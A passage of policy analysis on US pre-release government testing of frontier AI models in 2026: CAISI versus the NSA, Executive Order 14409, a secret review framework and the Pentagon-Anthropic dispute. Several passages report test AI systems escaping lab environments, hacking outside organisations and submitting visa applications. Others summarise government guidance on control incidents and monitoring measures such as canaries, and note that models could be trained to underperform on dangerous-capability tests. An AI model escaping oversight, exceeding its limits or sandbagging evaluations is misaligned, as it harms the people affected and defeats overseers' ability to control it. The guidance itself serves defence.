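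It also leaves out benefits. Anthropic's commitments on early testing and warnings could prevent harm long after June, and the threat of another order may make other developers more cooperative. An average of 100 units can also hide a small chance of a disaster, such as an attack that disables a power grid. An official responsible for preventing such an attack might reasonably accept a steady loss to defenders to make it less likely.

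The two sides of the calculation also affect each other, although it treats them as independent. Each flaw that defenders fix reduces what an adversary could do with a stolen or jailbroken model. Taking the model from the NSA and private defenders therefore raises the 100 units as well as causing the 3, and the longer the shutdown lasts, the more damage a later leak could do.

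## The dispute over who tests models before release

Anthropic promised in June to let government partners test its strongest models early. Officials had been arguing since the spring over whether new models should go first to CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, or to the intelligence agencies, and they had not yet decided.

### From the May agreements to the cancelled order

On May 5 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before public release. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Repeated refusals tell testers very little about a model beyond its safeguards, and testing it without them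 shows roughly what capabilities someone who stole the weights would have.

Specialists from other agencies could join CAISI's tests and regularly sent it feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements already allowed CAISI, a civilian unit, to test models in classified settings.

Within days, CAISI's staff took the announcement off NIST's website. They were instructed to do so but not told why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. In August, Gold reported for CNN that the White House had said the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The conflict is not obvious, because a draft of that order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The White House may have disliked Commerce announcing its own arrangements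 ahead of the president. Or the officials working on the order may not yet have agreed on CAISI's part in it, which fits better with what people were telling reporters that month.

*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described an administration sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". ONCD, the White House cyber office, had proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, while Commerce officials wanted testing to stay with civilians.

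Other aides, closer to the industry, opposed anything like government approval. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug", and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks quickly played down the remark. Sacks expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking skills within about six months and wanted the government to strengthen its systems in the meantime. He did not think American developers were the real issue. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

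Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that it "could dull America's edge". Industry allies inside the administration had lobbied against the draft, which would have imposed reporting requirements on companies building the most powerful systems. They thought it was too similar to the Biden order that Trump had repealed on his first day in office. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, had no reporting requirement, allowed up to 30 days for review, and did not mention CAISI.

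### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order the White House published contains all the arrangements for testing models before release. Trump gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classified test and designing the framework | Treasury; the Pentagon through the NSA director; Homeland Security through the CISA director | White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce through the NIST director |
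| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; others from the Pentagon as appropriate |
| Choosing trusted partners for early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reported that CAISI had no role in the order. The order does not name CAISI, but CAISI is part of NIST, whose director represents Commerce in the consultations and can bring in CAISI's testers, though he is not required to. The connection became closer in July, when Arvind Raman, the new NIST director, also became CAISI's acting head. Commerce has less say at the most important step, because the NIST director is not among the officials whom the NSA director consults about covered models.

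That step is loosely worded. The departments are to "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes covered, and the NSA director is to make "such a determination". Read strictly, this means he only sets the threshold, but it could also mean he decides which models pass it. He will probably do both, since his agency has most of the relevant skills.

The other two leaders contribute less to the testing. Treasury is mainly concerned with banks. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. It had also gone without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million.

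Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help it choose the trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Because the test measures only hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be covered, though CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons.

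Press accounts often misstate the 30-day period. Axios, for example, described access up to 30 days "before public release", but the order sets the period before release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner. If a developer planned to give a model to selected companies on September 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from August 2 under the order. If the 30 days came before public release, the government might have to wait until October 2, a month after the selected companies. Under that reading, the period would never begin for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the general public.

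However, the framework counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which leaves a gap when a developer releases a model directly to the public. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a company that offers the government access for a single afternoon is still within the framework.

Trump's statement that he was creating no mandatory licence applies only to section 3 of the order. Section 5 preserves the departments' existing legal powers, including export control. Lutnick could therefore require a licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although this looked odd when the administration had just disclaimed licensing.

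### Commerce or the NSA

Commerce officials argued, according to The Next Web, that companies would stop volunteering their models if the intelligence agencies did the testing. The worry is reasonable, because developers hand over models without safeguards and the NSA's work includes breaking into networks. CNN found that much of the industry saw CAISI as its natural contact, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the same week that Trump signed the order. But Anthropic had already worked with the intelligence agencies to run Mythos against classified systems, and some of its engineers were reportedly working at the NSA, so developers evidently will work with these agencies when it benefits them. They may also prefer CAISI partly because its mandate includes protecting American companies from foreign regulation, which is a strange duty for an agency that inspects those companies' models.

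Some officials also told CNN that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff for the job. This is a bold claim about a unit of roughly 30 people, although its 40 evaluations have given it a lot of practice and the NSA has published nothing comparable. The NSA has many more people who know how to attack a network. The two agencies already cooperate, and both examined Anthropic's attempted fixes in June. CAISI's expertise is a good reason to keep its staff on the work, but not a reason to put them under one department rather than another.

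The argument about publication is stronger. Senator Budd, the Republican who protested when the White House stopped CAISI's reports, wrote that open findings help all other researchers who build tests. He added that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. Supporters of secrecy can answer that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills is also a guide for attackers. That is a reason to withhold working exploits and some methods, but hardly the scores, which Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for the same American models.

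Commerce also warned that other countries would regard testing by spy agencies as weaponised. The law firm Ropes & Gray saw a similar problem for foreign developers, whose own governments might object if they sent models to an American signals intelligence agency. Commerce, a civilian department, weakened this argument in June when its order cut off British government testers and ended the European Union's offer of access to Mythos. Allies will probably judge American testing by what Washington does with the results, whichever agency runs it.

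Some tests do require classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The tester has to know the secret to recognise it in an answer. The NSA can also try a model on real classified networks, and it knows better than a civilian agency which weaknesses foreign services look for. Adler, however, was arguing for CAISI, which he called "essential for this testing". CAISI's agreements already covered classified settings, so it could do some of this work if other agencies shared what they knew.

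CAISI already kept some of its benchmark tasks private so that developers could not easily train on them. Secrecy also protects against a company training its model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, where it might prefer a low score. But CAISI published its method and results. If everything is secret, outsiders cannot point out mistakes, and a hacking test can become outdated within months.

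Intensive testing of a model with its safeguards removed may produce working attacks on real software, which are safer to keep on a classified system. But the NSA has its own uses for unpatched flaws, and the rules that keep a flaw secret from foreign intelligence services could also keep it from the company that needs to fix it. Officials who preferred CAISI told CNN that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. An engineer without a security clearance might be unable to read the full results for a model she had built, and under the order the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

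These arguments support doing certain tests in secret. They are a much weaker case for letting the NSA director decide which models count as dangerous, since he runs an agency that wants to use them. In a point that applies to either arrangement, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that developers have reasons to raise alarms about their models and a commercial interest in exaggerating what the models can do, so the government needs to be able to check for itself.

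### A threshold that developers cannot see

A developer must decide whether to offer a new model for review before knowing whether the model is covered. Ropes & Gray noted that the classified criteria would not go through notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and hears objections. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* pointed out that a company could underestimate its own model and release it, unknowingly breaking a voluntary commitment.

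Even a small chance that a model is covered can make it cheaper for the developer to ask for a review. Let *p* be the chance that the model is covered, *D* the cost of delaying release for a review, and *L* the loss if the developer releases a covered model without one and the government then intervenes. A review is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*, which means *p* is greater than *D*/*L*. If the delay costs $20 million and a forced withdrawal costs $400 million (both invented figures), a review is cheaper whenever the chance is above 5%.

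A developer could run a published test itself and would usually get a clear answer, so *p* would be close to 0 or 1. With a secret test, *p* might be 10% or 20% for a great many models. Cautious companies would then probably submit models that are nowhere near dangerous, and the government's few testers would have to spend time on them. A company that does not expect the government to act has a small *L* and no reason to come forward, so secrecy probably does nothing about careless developers.

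Developers can reduce the problem by asking early, or by letting the government test while they finish their own checks, which lowers *D*. But an early answer may become outdated. A newer version of Mythos Preview did twice as well as the first on the British institute's simulated network attack. A model can also improve without new training when a developer gives it better tools. The NSA director can also change the threshold without announcing it.

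Companies that deal with the NSA regularly will learn roughly where the threshold is, which gives them an advantage over newcomers and foreign firms. Secrecy has one benefit, since no company can design a model to fall just below a threshold it has never seen, but this does not require the government to keep everything vague. In August companies were still confused about what types of models the government meant to review, according to CNN, and the framework completed that month remained unpublished.

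### What happened to CAISI

By June 9 the Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while the departments carried out the new order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some of their colleagues complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. CNN later reported that the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and had barred it even from interagency meetings.

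After the June 12 export order, Chris Fall, CAISI's director, held technical meetings in Washington about Anthropic's models. Cairncross held separate meetings and, according to Axios, was also quarrelling with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The Journal had described the executive order as a win for both men.

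Despite the halt to publication, NIST's website in July carried a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by CAISI and the British institute. They found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out hacking operations. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding in an August letter to Lutnick. He complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate the models for both and publish as appropriate.

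Khanna was also writing about the director's job, which three people had held in four months:

- **Collin Burns**, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the post in April after four days. Khanna wrote that many blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer.
- **Chris Fall** took over the same month and resigned in July. Commerce said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out.
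- **Arvind Raman**, who had become director of NIST on June 30, has run CAISI as acting director since Fall left. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Raman had spent recent weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent job.

In July, Commerce expected to fill the post within weeks. It was still vacant on November 8, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Raman was therefore trying to run both a testing unit and all of NIST while the government worked out its approach to frontier models.

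CNN put CAISI's budget at under $15 million a year, and the Associated Press put it at $10 million, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Either figure is far below the $122 million that BIS spends on export enforcement. If the budget is $10 million and the staff is still about 30, CAISI has roughly $330,000 a year per employee to cover salaries and everything else, including the computing power needed to test large models. The computing power that Anthropic promised in June for government testing would help, but it would also make the testers depend on a company whose models they test.

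In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the unit six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Commerce offered to share control of the unit before the fight over the May agreements.

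The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported in November that CAISSI, as the unit was by then called, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being nearer the president might bring the testers more attention and perhaps more money. The critics have the better evidence so far, because Cairncross had already helped stop the unit's reports in June. An informal arrangement also makes it hard for Congress to know who is responsible for a result or the lack of one.

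### The October guidance

On October 16 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July OpenAI had disclosed that a system being tested had escaped its laboratory environment and hacked another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. The National Law Review called the guidance the first government effort to advise designers and deployers of agents on reducing the risks.

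The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits or escape human oversight. The AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, the agencies do not treat that in itself as a control incident, because someone instructed the agent to act. A company may find this distinction hard to apply until it knows why the agent acted.

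The advice assumes that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs and keep it away from the logs and monitors that track it. They should plant "canaries", digital tripwires that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, they should shut down the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights. Before restarting, they should check that the repaired controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it.

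Civilian and classified agencies wrote this together, which suggests that the dispute was never mainly technical, but it didn't settle who was in charge. After making any reports the law requires, companies are to voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with both CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. By then the White House was setting up another place to send those details.

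### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from Commerce. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

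In May, ONCD wanted a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The administration has not announced one, but by October the director was coordinating AI policy for the whole government, so the intelligence side had gained more than it asked for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration was leaving model safety to secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens this criticism somewhat, because his commission is the main federal consumer protection agency.

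The Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reported in the Semafor article *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force would commission a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

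Michael's system puts a Pentagon official in charge of the warnings. Companies that also follow the October guidance could end up reporting the same incident to CAISSI, the NSA and Michael. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not create a legal duty to notify anyone. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

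Other departments then organised themselves around the Force. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group and recommending prosecution priorities, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On December 3 the Force met six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, was not among them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026) noted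 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies choose and pay these auditors, and the Associated Press had reported a month earlier that large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or set aside their findings. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what government testing was for if companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. One answer is that a government tester can compare all the developers by the same measure, which an auditor working for one of them cannot do. The December commitments do not require that comparison. An independent committee of each company's board will review whether the company has kept to the accord, and each company will "aim" to convene its committee by January 31.

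## Why AI companies cooperate with government review

Companies have a strong reason to keep voluntary promises like those of December, because Commerce can issue another export order. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could make the next developer come forward, according to S&P Global. Kessler reminded Congress of the "tools at our disposal" but cited no law that would require developers to do so.

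The threat of an order can work even if the agencies never coordinate. A developer only has to believe that refusing one office's request makes an order from another more likely.

For Anthropic, the threat of a halt to sales matters much more than federal contracts do. Those contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a share-sale prospectus seen by Reuters and covered in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The June order stopped every sale of two products, and Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors the government could take similar action again. A developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality would have less to fear, because it could keep serving Americans under an order like June's.

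### What a developer decides before a release

A developer with a strong new model takes a risk by telling only one government office about it, because CAISI, the NSA, Commerce's export officials and the White House cyber office, ONCD, can each affect the release. When OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

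In public, developers talk more readily about the testing institutes than about the NSA. Altman said in September, without mentioning the NSA, that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improve, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic has worked with intelligence agencies on classified networks, but its June promise of early testing referred only to "government partners". OpenAI and Anthropic both have many foreign customers, who might not like hearing that an American spy agency examines the product first.

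The developer also has to decide what to hand over, and each item brings its own risk.

| What the developer hands over | What it can gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date and its own test results | Officials can object before customers depend on the model | A request to delay |
| The model with its safeguards | Testers may find a jailbreak before attackers do | A finding that officials use to justify an order |
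| The model without its safeguards | A measure of what a thief would get | Leaks, or a score that makes it a covered model |
| Names of early customers | Clearance to supply them | Objections to a customer, or leaks to competitors |

Anthropic has already had officials object to a customer, the South Korean telecommunications firm on its Mythos list.

Testing an early version of a model leaves months to fix whatever testers find, but the finished model may behave differently. Results from a nearly finished version are more accurate, but by then the developer may have promised customers a release date. Officials have asked for models as close to launch as possible, so the government will probably learn of some dangers late. The developer may also be using the model internally before launch. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*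 that critics call such internal use a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Thirteen days after the order against Anthropic, Axios reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

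OpenAI's results give that some support. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. Sol also found bugs in the Firefox and Chromium browsers, but did not turn them into a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI therefore judged Sol to be below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy.

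OpenAI presented the phased release partly as its own precaution against what such tests might miss. But Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day and called the change "bad news", so the government's request was probably decisive.

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and because it wanted to work out a repeatable process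 with the administration for later models.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light," saying, "No such permission is required or granted." But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

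### Whether cooperation protected Anthropic

Anthropic had also dealt with officials before its launch, and Commerce ordered it to cut off foreign access three days afterwards.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before release | Company gave officials the date; by one account the government tested and approved the model | Company showed officials its plans and the model's abilities |
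| Government action | Export order after release | Request before release |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody | About 20 companies at first |
| Time until general access | 19 days from the order | 13 days from the preview |

If that account of testing and approval is right, clearance from one part of the government did not bind the others. Executive Order 14409 does not prevent this, since it leaves Commerce's export powers intact. A developer can satisfy the testers and still receive a letter from Lutnick, especially if someone finds a new jailbreak after launch.

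OpenAI may have fared better because it agreed to limit its model when officials asked. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns about Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic denied refusing to resolve the problem. But two cases are too few to show whether cooperation made the difference, because OpenAI also had other advantages. It had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, it could limit its model before anyone depended on it, and it had no ongoing dispute with the Pentagon.

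Amazon itself reported the jailbreak to the White House, so staying silent would not have protected Anthropic. A developer that works with large partners has to assume that the government will hear about serious problems anyway, which is a good reason to report them first.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by the August 1 deadline, and the White House briefed companies on it on August 4. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026) also listed Microsoft among the attendees. Their agreement does not show that they have submitted models, but Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive".

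The administration decided not to publish the text. Sources who knew about the meetings described its main terms to Axios:

- A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses national security risks. The officials did not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also has a clause against reading it as a restriction on open models after their release.
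- Several offices take part in the 30-day review instead of one agency.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

It is unclear whose employees the last term covers, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to volunteer. Nolan thought it might keep the developer's staff from using the model freely while the government examined it. That would make review much more burdensome, because developers use new models in their own work. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had predicted that the framework would set rules on confidentiality and insider risk for the government's access, so the limits may apply to officials.

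Companies that were not at the briefing know even less about the process, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that they would stay out of it as a result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The exclusion of open models could help or hurt the companies that make them. These companies avoid a possible 30-day wait, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry US officials most. That probably matters little, since a Chinese company was unlikely to volunteer and American testers can download its models anyway.

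The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argued in its complaint that the records would be useful only for weeks because new models were already going through the secret review. Arthur Rothrock, whose company had sued over the June order, gave a supporting declaration.

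The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

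On October 30, ONCD told the group that it was withholding all 30 remaining records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply. The index lists a seven-page framework dated July 31 and a seven-page draft executive order dated May 24. The other 28 are 27 emails and a Commerce letter, all telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

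Among its reasons for secrecy, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to ONCD. Withholding the names is reasonable, since a competitor could use them. The national security claim is plausible for the details of a hacking test, but much weaker for a definition of "state-of-the-art" that officials had already discussed with a room full of companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that officials could withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest.

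### Is this licensing?

The administration rejects this charge. The section of the executive order that set up the testing scheme rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, and the White House maintains that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI waited 13 days in June and July, though no law required it to.

Critics with very different politics disagree and see the system as a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does, because the June order implicitly threatens every later developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the system since Mythos as informal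 licensing without consistent rules.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, feared political abuse, such as a president secretly naming his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the list of partners is secret. The think tank also accepted that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

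The best evidence for the critics comes from the government's own index. Its records about trusted partners run from June 25 to September 17 and average more than two a week. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, so officials kept clearing early users for ten weeks afterward, which looks like a routine. The government cited only the May draft of the executive order as its legal authority, and Trump had not yet signed it. Officials would need special authority to forbid a sale, though perhaps not to ask a company for a favour.

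Other evidence favours the administration. A licensing system would normally cover everyone who sells the product, but the current review process leaves out open models and appears to leave out many less advanced companies. It can also be quick, since GPT-5.6 reached the public in 13 days, while an ordinary export application can take up to 90. Officials can adjust a voluntary process as models improve, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set a threshold that no existing model met. But flexibility helps a company only if it can predict what officials will want, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process even though its own review was quick.

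Whether government review is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that declines a request and releases anyway. If Commerce takes no action, review is voluntary, though developers are under some pressure to agree, but if it sends a letter each time, they effectively need permission. Anthropic is the closest example, but the two sides dispute whether it refused anything, and Commerce could also cite a reported jailbreak. Kessler's testimony suggests that a letter is likely. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for the few companies with the strongest closed models, but an exaggeration for the rest of the industry.

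Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that officials should be able to block unsafe model releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It has also proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents soon after they happen.

### Whether pressure produces more disclosure

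A threat makes a developer more open only if openness lowers the chance of punishment. Let *L* be the developer's loss from an export order, *s* the chance of an order if it keeps a problem to itself, *d* the chance if it reports the problem, and *C* its other losses from reporting. The developer is better off reporting when (*s* − *d*) × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose an order would cost a developer $400 million, and reporting a problem costs $20 million in delay and staff time. If the chance of an order is 15% for a developer that stays silent and 5% for one that reports, reporting saves $40 million on average, which is more than it costs. If officials often act on what developers tell them, and the chance of an order after reporting rises to 12%, reporting saves only $12 million and a cautious company keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger of punishing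 developers for what they disclose. If reporting a problem makes an order more likely than hiding it does, a more expensive order makes silence more attractive.

Since June, some developers have become more open about their failures. Over the summer, they disclosed break-ins by models under test, and OpenAI reported two more breaches hours after the August 4 briefing. The developers may have feared another order, or they may have worried that the victims would go public first.

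More useful evidence would come from comparing the months before and after June 12. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, so its later count, adjusted for the number of new models, would show whether developers submit more of them. Submission dates matter as much as the count, because the government gets less warning if developers submit more models but do so three weeks before launch instead of three months. Jailbreak reports are another sign. Pressure is working if developers tell officials before a partner like Amazon does, and failing if officials keep hearing from others first.

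Some concealment would be harder to detect. Companies might write less in their public safety reports, test for fewer dangerous abilities so that they have nothing to hand over, or keep strong models for internal use. The framework excludes developers of open models, so they offer a rough comparison. If closed developers began to publish less after June while open developers did not, pressure would be a likely cause.

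Few of these figures are public. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. Officials could release yearly totals of submissions, reported jailbreaks and days of notice without naming a company or describing an attack. The one count in the index from the Protect Democracy case, 28 records about trusted partners, measures how often the government cleared customers, not how often developers reported a problem.

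## Conflicting security requirements for AI suppliers

Government agencies may make conflicting demands of an AI developer. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that on June 3 the Pentagon reaffirmed its finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. On June 12 Commerce restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which officials attributed to Fable's weak safeguards.

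Commerce worried that foreign users would get help with hacking, and the Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse requests from its own officers. In principle, a model could satisfy both by refusing the hackers and obeying the officers. But developers build many limits into a model through training, and a model usually can't check who is typing. The filters around a model are also imprecise. The classifier that Anthropic added to satisfy Commerce also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

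### The contract terms

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 the terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without human direction.

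For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

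Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while declaring it a supply-chain risk would treat it as a danger to national security.

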